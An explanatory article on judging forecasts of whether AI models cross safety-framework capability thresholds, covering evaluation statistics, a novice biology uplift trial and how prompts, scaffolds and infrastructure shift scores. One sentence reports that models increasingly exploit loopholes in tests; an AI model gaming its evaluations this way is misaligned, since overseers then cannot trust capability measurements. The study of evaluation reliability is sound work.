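# Judging AI capability forecasts when it is unclear whether a threshold was crossed

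## What has to be true for a model to have crossed a capability threshold?

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which an AI developer's own policy, or a law, requires extra safeguards or other action. Thresholds cover dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, breaking into well-defended computer systems or automating AI research. Developers set out their thresholds in documents called safety frameworks, the first of which appeared in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with a published framework and found capability thresholds in nine.

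When a model reaches a threshold, its developer has to guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) more closely and restrict what users can do with the model. In nine of the frameworks, the developer also commits to holding back a release if the safeguards are not ready, and in eight, to halting development. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses two levels. It requires safeguards before release for a model at the "High" level, and during development for one at the "Critical" level, even if the company does not plan to release it.

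To find out where a model stands, developers run capability evaluations, which are structured tests of what it can do. Evaluators give the model tasks, often with tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, and grade the results. The test may be a set of exam questions, a simulated network to break into, or an exercise in which biologists try to plan an attack with the model's help and then rate how useful it was. Different thresholds call for different tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, lists one set of evaluations for High biological abilities and another for Critical ones.

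### Why forecast a crossing at all?

An evaluation needs a model that is at least partly trained, and by then the developer may already have taken some of the risk. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) separates two cases. If the worry is that people will misuse the model, thorough tests after training may come early enough, because the developer can still decide not to release it, provided nobody steals it first. If the worry is that the model itself pursues aims its makers did not intend, training it and using it inside the company could already do the damage. OpenAI has also moved towards earlier judgements. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which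 a model learns from rewards for successful attempts.

A pre-training forecast is a prediction, made before training begins, about whether the finished model will reach a given threshold. A useful one includes a probability and a date. The standard method is to test current models for "precursor" abilities, which are easier skills that should appear before the dangerous one. If the precursors are missing, the developer assumes it can safely scale up by some further amount, called the safety buffer.

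The method has a poor record. Anthropic included a sixfold scaling buffer in its first framework, the 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy. In an October 2024 review, included in the policy's change log (Anthropic 2026), the company conceded that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer. It had relied on rough predictions of the buffer because its techniques could not produce confident ones. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that better techniques would be enough, because the dangerous ability might follow its precursor before the next scheduled test, or the same improvement might produce both at once.

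One would at least like to learn from the misses. That requires knowing, once the model exists, whether it crossed.

### Thresholds in numbers and thresholds in words

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released with the model in September, gives a clear example of a numerical cutoff. In two long virology tasks, the model has to design the whole process of acquiring a pathogen. Anthropic regards an end-to-end score above 0.80 as notable. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one task and 0.87 on the other, so it clearly exceeded the cutoff on both.

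Anthropic's policy defines its thresholds in words, not by a number such as 0.80. A model has "CB-1" (chemical and biological) capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. A higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons, and the card's summary describes it as "functionally replacing rare expert talent". OpenAI's High threshold for biology is also defined in words, and requires the model to give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021.

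Nobody can measure "significantly help" directly, because that would require giving the model to would-be attackers and observing what they did. Developers use proxy tests instead and then judge what the results imply about the threshold. For CB-1, the proxies disagreed. Besides the virology tasks, Mythos 5.1 was tested on virology questions with images and scored 0.58, while human experts average 0.221. On a test of designing DNA fragments that evade gene-synthesis companies' screening, it met all the criteria for only one pathogen out of ten, and even the "low concern" level requires all ten. Anthropic has limited trust in the DNA test because its grading can pass designs that would not work and fail some that might. No formula combines the results, so Anthropic weighed them using its own judgment and concluded that the model "may cross" CB-1.

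The judgement on CB-2 relied more on expert opinion. Experts in chemical and biological defence worked through attack scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). Two chemistry experts gave it a 3, comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it a 0. The median among the biologists was 2, and no expert gave it a 4. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed that a crossing was unlikely but objected that the decision relied so much on the subjective ratings of what may have been fewer than ten experts. That seems a fair complaint, because the chemists' scores varied so widely that the result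 depends a good deal on who is chosen as a rater.

A developer can make a threshold more definite by writing numbers into it, as Magic, a company that builds coding models, has partly done. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reproduces Magic's cyber threshold. One clause describes a model that cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding new software flaws, or of breaking critical infrastructure, at least tenfold. Another describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing who has "a substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. The threshold is still not easy to measure, because someone has to estimate an attacker's costs with and without the model and decide what chance is substantial.

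Some thresholds also depend on facts outside the model. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, point out that OpenAI words its cyber thresholds in terms of what a model can do, while Google DeepMind words its own in terms of additional expected harm. They compute the expected harm from one kind of attack as

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success.

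The number of attempts depends on how many attackers there are and who has access to the model, so the same model could meet OpenAI's High threshold without meeting Google DeepMind's. Developers also reword their thresholds. Anthropic revised its novel-weapons threshold in May 2026, so a forecast made that April about "the novel-weapons threshold" referred to a slightly different definition from the one applied to Mythos 5.1 in September.

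### One model, three crossings

In a hypothetical case, a developer plans a model called Heron. The developer's framework has a threshold for any model that can break into a well-defended company network without human help. As a proxy, the developer builds 40 simulated networks and sets the cutoff at 24 successful break-ins. In January, before training begins, its forecasters put a 70% probability on Heron "crossing the threshold by the end of June".

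When Heron finishes training in May, it can break into well-defended networks. This is the **true crossing**. Nobody has observed it yet, but it has happened whether or not anyone ever tests for it.

In June the testers run Heron on the 40 networks and it breaks into 19. The ability is there and the test did not show it, which makes this a missed crossing. In August the testers give the same model better tools and it breaks into 29. Now there is a **measured crossing**: the result has passed the line set for it. (The opposite error is possible too. Had the simulated networks been softer than real ones, a weaker model could have scored 29 without being able to do what the threshold describes. That would be a false crossing.)

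The company was uneasy about the 19 and did not wait for August. In late June it announced that it could not rule out the ability and would treat Heron as having reached the threshold. This announcement is the **declared crossing**, which came after the true crossing and before the measured one.

Real declarations often look like Heron's. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This precaution is compatible with the models having the ability or lacking it. The wording can also vary within a single document, as it does in the card for Mythos 5.1. In the summary, Anthropic judges that the model "has" CB-1 capabilities. A few pages later, it writes that it is difficult to say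 with full confidence whether a model passes the threshold, and that it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as passing. In the results section, it writes that the capabilities "may cross" the threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, uses "we treat". These differences hardly matter for choosing safeguards, which are the same in each case, but they matter a lot to someone who had bet on whether the model would cross the threshold.

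A declaration can also change within weeks. On 7 August 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released, and was pausing some work. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold. By 2 September, OpenAI had declared that Astra had reached it, according to *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* (Kovacs, 2026). (A zero-day is a software flaw still unknown to the software's makers.) These dates show what OpenAI was prepared to assert at the time and don't establish when Astra acquired the ability.

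Once a developer has made an early declaration and put the necessary safeguards in place, it has lost its main reason to find out whether the model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic notes that in cases where it already has those safeguards, it may spend less time discussing the question. This is sensible risk management, but it makes capability forecasts harder to judge.

### From scores to abilities

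Why not just say that the true crossing is whatever a good enough test shows? Because a score is evidence about an ability, and the step from one to the other needs assumptions. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI evaluators usually leave these assumptions unstated, and that they should start from an explicit theory of what it means to be capable at a task, as psychologists do when they design tests for people. The simplest such theory treats an observed score φ as a true score θ plus an error ε:

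φ = θ + ε, where ε averages zero and does not depend on θ.

If that holds, repeated testing brings the average score closer and closer to the truth. Jo and Wilson think it fails for AI models, whose performance shifts systematically with the phrasing of a question, the settings of the model and the surrounding context. They add a term for each:

φ = θ + s(phrasing) + r(settings) + g(context) + … + ε.

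Repeating a measurement under the same conditions reduces the influence of ε but doesn't change the other terms. Heron's results of 19 and 29 could both be accurate measurements of how it performs under the conditions when each was taken.

The theory also determines how to combine the parts. Most benchmarks report an average over questions. Other theories treat an ability as a set of skills, and then it matters whether a task needs all of them or any one of them. A network break-in is closer to needing all of them, as Anterola and colleagues assume when they multiply the success rates of an attack's successive stages. Suppose a break-in has five stages and the model gets through each one 80% of the time, given that it got through the earlier ones. Averaging over stages gives 80%, but the chance of completing the whole break-in is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Which figure to compare with the threshold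 depends on how the threshold defines being able to break in, which we can't determine from the data.

Passing a test is also stronger evidence than failing one, so tests can give a lower bound on a model's ability but no upper bound. Barnett and Thiergart argue that completing a task proves a model can do at least that much. A model that fails may still have the ability, and better prompts, better tools or further training could draw it out. They cite a test on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a class of software flaws and later, with new software around it, exploited 71% at a single attempt.

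A success shows only that the model can do the test task, and only if the model did not exploit a loophole in the test, which Bengio and colleagues report has become more common. Whether the model has crossed the threshold still depends on the judgement about proxies. A failure is some evidence of inability, though weak. Suppose that Heron's forecasters start from their 70%, and that a model passes the test 60% of the time if it has the ability and 5% of the time if it does not. By Bayes' rule, a pass raises the probability that the model has the ability from 70% to about 97%, while a fail lowers it only to about 50%. If the test instead detected the ability 95% of the time, a fail would lower the probability to about 11%. The weight of a failure therefore depends on how often the test would have detected the ability, which evaluators seldom know. For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart accept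 in principle a partial solution, which is that testers only need to be better than attackers at drawing the ability out. They do not think current testing meets that standard.

The January forecast gave a 70% chance of a crossing by the end of June, but it did not specify whether that meant the true, declared or measured crossing. Heron had the ability in May and the developer declared the crossing in late June, so the forecasters favored the correct outcome for both of those events. They favored the wrong outcome for the measured crossing, because Heron passed no test until August. A critic and a defender of the forecasters could each pick the reading that suits them. The declared crossing is the easiest to check, but the developer controls it, and a nervous company can make a forecast come true by announcing a crossing. The true crossing is the one that matters for safety, but we know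 when Heron's happened only because the example stipulates it.

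## How far can a test score move by chance?

Chance affected both of Heron's scores, the 19 break-ins out of 40 in June and the 29 with better tools in August. The developer could have built 40 slightly different networks, and Heron might have broken into more or fewer of them. Heron might also have scored differently on the same 40 if the testers had run it again, because a language model picks its words partly at random and one early choice can change how the rest of a long task goes.

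Much of the current practice for handling both kinds of luck goes back to Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, which brought the statistics of experiments to AI testing. Miller treats the tasks in a test as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool. The model's true score is its average over the whole pool. The variance of the measured score, meaning its average squared distance from the true one, then splits into two parts:

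variance of the score = (variance between tasks + average variance between runs of the same task) / number of tasks.

Two tests with the same average score can differ in how much results vary between questions and between attempts at the same question. NIST's *New Report*, an overview from the US standards agency, describes two sets of reasoning puzzles on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about simple tables, the models were consistent across attempts at the same question but did much better on some questions than on others. On puzzles about the validity of arguments, their results varied less between questions and more between attempts.

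Whether the luck of the task draw matters depends on which threshold crossing one means. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) separates "benchmark accuracy", a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", its performance on all questions of that kind. Heron's measured crossing concerns only these 40 networks, so only variation between runs can affect it. The true crossing concerns well-defended networks in general, so both variation between runs and the choice of networks matter.

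### The standard error of a success rate

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the true one. If the model attempts each of n tasks once and either passes or fails, and its success rate is p, then

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

In June, Heron's rate was 19/40, or 47.5%, with a standard error of 7.9 percentage points that covers both kinds of luck. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 32% to 63%, which includes the cutoff of 24 networks, or 60%. August's rate of 72.5% has an interval from about 59% to 86%, which also just includes 60%. So neither result shows which side of the cutoff Heron's true rate was on. The 25-point improvement is harder to attribute to luck. Its standard error is about 10.6 points, so the better tools probably did help.

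The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of n, the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. That is a lot of work when each task is a network somebody has to build.

The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution (the bell curve), which describes averages well only when there are many observations. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured how often intervals calculated this way contain the true success rate on small tests. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies using the bell curve.) They simulated 80,000 test results for models with known success rates, with 3 to 100 questions per test. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time at 100 questions, and less often on smaller tests.

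A shortfall of 2.5 points at 100 questions is small. The formula fails much more seriously when a model gets everything wrong, which is a common result on tests of dangerous abilities. With no successes in 20 tasks, p and the standard error are both 0, so the interval shrinks to a single point and wrongly implies that the model is certain to fail. Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements, the Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian one. For 0 out of 20, both reach up to about 16%, so a model that fails 20 attempted break-ins could still succeed at one in seven.

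Bowyer and colleagues largely agree with Miller, although they present their paper as a correction to the practice Miller recommended. Miller's formulas assume a large number of questions, and Miller suggests that new tests have at least 1,000. Threshold tests rarely have close to that many, so Bowyer and colleagues' warning about small tests fully applies.

All these intervals account only for chance, not for shifts caused by the prompt, the model's settings or the grader. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) warns that ignoring such shifts does more harm as the test grows.

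### Tasks that come in families

The standard error formula also assumes that the tasks are independent, but often they are not. A reading test may include several questions about one passage, and a coding test may take dozens of bugs from one software project. A model that misinterprets the passage will probably get most of its questions wrong, so ten such questions provide less information than ten unrelated ones.

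Miller's correction adds a term for each pair of tasks in the same group:

clustered standard error = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)).

SE is the ordinary standard error, sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different tasks from the same group, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all such pairs, counting each in both orders. If scores within a group rise and fall together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Miller found that the correction raised the standard error for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On another reading test, it raised the standard error by only a tenth.

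Survey statisticians have a shortcut that works before anyone runs the test. With m tasks in each group, the standard error grows by a factor of about

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ measures how alike the tasks in a group are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than any others and 1 if the model always passes or fails them together. Suppose Heron's developer had made its 40 networks from eight basic designs, with five variants of each, and that ρ was 0.5. The factor is √3, the standard error rises from 7.9 to 13.7 points, and the 40 networks are worth about 13 independent ones.

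*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) compared such predictions with real results. One test consisted of school maths problems that were variants of a smaller number of templates. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, the score typically varied by 2.7 points from draw to draw. With 100 problems from only 10 templates, it varied by 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score about half the time. The shortcut correctly predicted an increase but underestimated it by 13 to 21% until Qiu allowed for the limited number of templates. Grouping had less effect on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from 12 projects, where 40 tasks from two projects measured the score about as precisely as 26 tasks chosen at random.

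Corrections made after testing need many groups of tasks. When all 40 of Qiu's software tasks came from two projects, intervals built by resampling whole projects contained the true score 53% of the time, and with a single project they never did. Results from earlier models on the same test can make up for having too few groups, and as few as three earlier models gave Qiu a good estimate for a typical new one. A developer that tests every new model on the same simulated networks should already have these results.

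### Running the same test again

Testers can measure run-to-run variation by repeating the test. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three open-weight models on SWE-bench Verified, each with two scaffolds (the software around a model that supplies its tools and memory). Each combination of model and scaffold was run ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 points. Scores still varied when the temperature was set to zero, which should make a model always choose the most likely next word, because rounding and the way servers process requests differ between runs.

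The swings can be far larger on a single long task. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of office work in business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another.

Averaging over repeated runs reduces this variation but does nothing about the choice of tasks. With K runs of each task, Miller's formula becomes

variance of the score = (variance between tasks + variance between runs / K) / number of tasks.

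In Miller's example, the model's chances of solving the tasks are spread evenly from zero to 100%. Running each task twice cuts the total variance by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

The figures from Bjarnason and colleagues allow a similar estimate for a real test. One of their configurations solved 34.4% of the 500 tasks on average, so the formula for a single run gives a standard error of about 2.1 points. Its scores varied between runs by about 1.5 points. Squaring both numbers shows that run-to-run variation made up roughly half of the variance. Averaging ten runs would reduce the standard error to about 1.6 points, but reducing it below about 1.5 would require more tasks, regardless of the number of runs.

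On some tests, reruns add even less. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's data in which the model either solved the task every time or failed it every time in 83% of the sets of repeated runs. If the runs had been independent, this would have happened in about 60% of the sets.

When two models are compared on the same questions, however, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) finds that run-to-run variation is usually the larger problem. A hard question lowers both models' scores, so much of the variation from the choice of questions cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. On a coding test with 164 questions, pairing the models and averaging their runs lowered the smallest statistically significant difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. A developer checking a threshold compares one model's score with a fixed line, so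 the variation from the choice of questions does not cancel.

Detecting small differences takes a lot of data, even in paired comparisons. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference between two models four times out of five takes about 969 independent questions, under fairly favourable assumptions. For SWE-bench Verified, *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports an estimate by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs of the whole test, and a 1-point gain about 36.

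A threshold should also be defined for a specific number of attempts. The configuration that solved 34.4% of tasks in a single attempt solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% all five times. It would therefore pass a 50% threshold only if one success in five attempts were enough. The 52.9% figure matters for an attacker who can try again after a failure, but not for someone who gets one chance.

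### A model at 45% and a line at 50%

To see how often luck produces the wrong verdict, suppose a threshold covers any model that succeeds at 50% or more of a broad class of tasks. The developer tests the model on 40 independent tasks and also treats a score of 50% or more as crossing. The model's true success rate is 45%, so it has not crossed the threshold.

The standard error is again 7.9 points, and the model is 5 points short of the threshold. The binomial distribution gives the chance of each possible number of successes. It shows that the model would reach 20 or more, a false crossing, about 32% of the time. With 400 tasks, the chance of a false crossing falls to about 2.5%.

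Chance can just as easily put a score below the threshold when the model has crossed it. A model whose true rate is 55% has crossed the threshold, but on 40 tasks it scores below it about 21% of the time. With 400 tasks, this happens about 2% of the time.

| True success rate | Chance of reaching the line with 40 tasks | With 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 13% | under 0.1% |
| 45% | 32% | 2.5% |
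| 50% | 56% | 52% |
| 55% | 79% | 98% |
| 60% | 93% | over 99.9% |

A larger test helps a great deal in every row except the middle one, where the model is exactly on the line and the verdict is about equally likely to go either way however many tasks there are. The number of tasks needed rises steeply near the line. Keeping the chance of a false crossing below 5% takes somewhat under 300 tasks if the true rate is 45%, and nearly 7,000 if it is 49%. A developer can instead use a guard band, a range of scores close to the line for which it gives no firm verdict.

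Now suppose the developer runs five independent tests of 40 tasks each, and any pass counts as a crossing. The 45% model fails a single test 68% of the time, so it fails all five about 15% of the time (0.68⁵) and produces a false crossing about 85% of the time. A developer can get this result without being careless or dishonest, by testing several versions of a model during training, or by using several proxies and acting on the most worrying one.

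Acting on any pass almost never misses a real crossing. The 55% model would fail all five tests less than once in a thousand times. If the developer instead required a pass on all five, it would miss that model's crossing about 70% of the time. The developer could keep the any-pass rule and raise the pass mark from 20 to 26. That would reduce false crossings for a 45% model to about 4%, but the developer would then miss the 55% model's crossing about half the time.

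Pooling the results works better than any of these rules. When the same data are treated as one test of 200 tasks, the 45% model produces a false crossing about 9% of the time, and the 55% model's crossing is missed about 7% of the time. If more caution is needed, the developer can lower the score that counts as a crossing on the pooled test and state how many false crossings it will accept.

The 85% figure depends on each test using new tasks. If the same 40 tasks were rerun five times, the chance selection of those tasks would affect all five scores. If the model also got the same result on a given task every time, the five scores would be identical and the chance would stay at 32%.

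A forecaster who knew that the model's true rate would be exactly 45% should still put the probability of a measured crossing at 32% if the developer plans one test, and at 85% if it plans five and counts any pass. The forecaster's belief about the model is the same in both cases. Anyone who scores a forecast of a measured crossing therefore needs to know how many tests the forecaster expected, but few forecasts include that number.

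### A trial with 153 novices

Some thresholds, such as Anthropic's CB-1, concern how much a model helps novices. The closest thing to a direct measurement is to give the model to some novices but not others and compare their results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, which used harmless materials in place of dangerous ones.

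Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and assigned them at random to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was completing the three core tasks (cells, DNA and virus). The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

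Four people in the AI group completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759), but this does not rule out that the models helped.

With only nine successes among 153 people, the study can't show whether AI raised or lowered the success rate. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half. Nine successes were also too few for the test the researchers had first registered, which relies on the bell curve, so they switched to an exact test designed for small counts before seeing which group was which.

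The trial had seemed large enough because the researchers expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. At those rates, about 75 people per group would give a 90% chance of detecting the difference, which is called the trial's statistical power. Far fewer people finished in either group, which lowered the power. The researchers calculated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

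Bayes' rule shows how little a non-significant result should change someone's mind. Suppose they think AI is equally likely to double the odds or make no difference. The trial would give a non-significant result 64% of the time if AI doubles the odds, and at least 95% of the time if it makes no difference. Learning that the result was not significant should therefore lower their probability of a doubling from 50% to about 40%. The same calculation for a tripling gives about 22%, so the trial is better evidence against large effects.

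Other results from the trial suggest that AI may have helped somewhat. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025). The researchers tested four tasks separately, in two versions of the data, and did not adjust for the number of tests. They argue that each task reflects a distinct skill and that an adjustment would be too strict. But the cell-growing result is only suggestive, because four independent comparisons at the 5% level have about a 19% chance of producing at least one false positive. Five threshold tests often produce a false crossing for the same reason.

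Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect is positive. Participants with AI also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The pooled estimate is probably the best single summary of the evidence, because it uses far more of the data than a comparison based on the nine people who finished. It deserves somewhat less weight, though, because the researchers turned to the pooled model only after completion rates proved so low.

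In a survey accompanying the trial, experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. In the AI group, 5.2% did, with a Wilson interval of roughly 2% to 13%. The 27% forecast was therefore much too high, though the trial did not settle whether the models helped.

A significant effect in a trial is one that chance would seldom produce, but a threshold for "significantly" helping novices requires a large effect, and Anthropic doesn't specify how large. The trial is compatible with the mid-2025 models having crossed the threshold if a 1.4-fold improvement is enough, but it is fairly good evidence that they hadn't if a tripling is required.

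## How much do the prompt, the software and the grader change the score?

More tasks and more runs don't correct an error that affects the whole test in the same way. If Heron's testers had tried it on 4,000 networks under a memory limit that crashed one attempt in ten, their score would have been very precise but still distorted by the crashes.

Suppose the scores from different reasonable set-ups have a standard deviation of τ, and the developer uses only one set-up. The typical distance between its score and the model's average over all of them is then

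total error = √(p(1 − p)/n + τ²).

If the standard deviation between set-ups (τ) is 5 points and the model succeeds about half the time, the standard error of the score is 9.4 points with 40 tasks and still 5.1 points with 4,000. Only testing in more than one set-up reduces the error that comes from the choice of set-up. The size of that error depends on which part of the set-up changes, such as the prompt, the software or the grader.

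### Wording and answer format

Much of the worry about wording goes back to *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023), which tested changes to the formatting of questions that left their meaning the same. These included changes to colons, spacing, capital letters and the numbering of the options. Across 53 tasks with ten formats each, the median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 points. The largest gap was 76 points, for Meta's LLaMA-2-13B. A format that suited one model often did not suit another.

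Those models are long obsolete, and the effect on newer ones is smaller. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 on six multiple-choice tests. The most harmful kind of typing error lowered the average score by 6.5 points for Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5. Paraphrasing the questions lowered it by 0.4 points for Opus 4.5 and 5.7 for GPT-5.

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) found that the prompt had almost no effect on scores on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. Ku used three prompts: the bare question, a long instruction to reason like an expert, and an order to reply with a single letter. For both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, scores under the three prompts were equivalent within 2 points. GPT-5 could reason at length before answering in Ku's experiment, whereas Romanou and colleagues had set it to reason as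 little as possible, which may explain much of the difference between their results. But both models scored about 98% or 99% on Ku's questions, which leaves little room for a prompt to help or hurt.

Some reported ranges exaggerate how much wording changes a score. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) tested eight small open models on about 20 rewordings of each problem. Its worst case counts a problem only if the model gets every version right, and its best case counts a problem if the model gets at least one version right. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, scored 93.4% on school maths problems as originally worded, 38.2% in the worst case and 99.2% in the best case. The worst case does not mean that an unlucky wording of the test would have given a score of 38%, because a model that got each of 20 versions right 95% of the time, independently, would get all 20 right only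 36% of the time.

The largest swings often come from how answers are scored. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave Google's Gemma-2 the same science questions with 12 prompts. Under the usual rigid scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When an AI judge decided whether each answer meant the same as the correct one, the standard deviation fell to half a point. A fine-tuned model in *Augur* (2026) went from 0% to 73% on 11 cases when the prompt changed, because under the first prompt it gave answers outside the five permitted options. Failures like these make a model look less able than it is, so testers can miss that it has crossed a threshold, but they can easily catch most of these failures by reading a sample of the failed answers.

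### The scaffold

A scaffold can limit a model as well as help it. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open-weight models on 642 coding tasks in three scaffolds. One scaffold offered only a command line and stopped any command after 30 seconds. The other two added tools for searching and editing files and had no such limit. The model Inkling scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one of the scaffolds than in the other two, while the other models showed no comparable gap.

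The scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, against 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. But even a small share of the variance can correspond to a difference in score that determines whether a model crosses a threshold. If a model succeeds 46.5% of the time in one scaffold and 53.5% in another, the scores differ by seven points, but the scaffold accounts for only about 0.5% of the variance between attempts.

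Other comparisons have found larger effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists a gain of 14 to 16 points on SWE-bench Verified when Grok 4 used xAI's own scaffold instead of a public one. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a preregistered study by Starace of five models and three scaffolds, in which the same model's score on a test for AI assistants differed by up to 28 points between scaffolds.

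The largest gap among many comparisons is usually partly due to luck, especially on a short test. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o scored between 40% and 67% on customer service tasks, depending on the scaffold. The test had only 15 tasks, so the gap was four tasks, and the noise in a single trial was about two tasks.

A developer also can't use a correction from someone else's test, because the effect of changing the scaffold varies between tests. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how closely results from different scaffolds agree on which models are better, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The estimates range from 0.15 on a web-browsing test to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, although the 0.15 estimate is very uncertain.

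It is also unclear whether the choice of scaffold will affect scores less as models improve. *Harness-Bench* (2026) compares results from seven scaffolds. On a lenient measure of success, the scores of models with higher averages varied less between scaffolds (a correlation of −0.73). When only full marks counted as success, that relationship disappeared (+0.16).

### The computing environment

A model that writes and runs programs can fail a task because of a problem with the computer it uses. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, two of the scaffolds used a different copy of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, than the grader did. In 13 attempts, the model rebuilt a component with the scaffold's copy and the grader then crashed, so those failures are not evidence about the model's coding.

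Segato (2026) measured such effects for Anthropic in *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*. The study began when Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, did not match the public leaderboard. Each task runs in a container, a sealed-off part of a computer with its own allowance of memory and processing power. Container software has one setting for how much memory it reserves for a process and another for how much the process can use before the software kills it. Anthropic had set both to the same value, so a brief spike in memory use could end an attempt that was going well.

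Segato then ran the test with the same model, scaffold and tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no cap.

| Resources allowed | Attempts lost to infrastructure errors | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | within noise (P = 0.40) |
| No cap | 0.5% | +6 points (P < 0.01) |

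Up to three times the recommended amount, the extra resources mostly prevented crashes. The score barely changed, because most attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the extra resources let AI models solve tasks in new ways. In one task, fitting a statistical model, some AI models start by installing a large collection of data science packages. Under a tight memory limit, the installation runs out of memory, and only an AI model that writes the mathematics from scratch can succeed. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.5 points across 227 problems with ten attempts at each.

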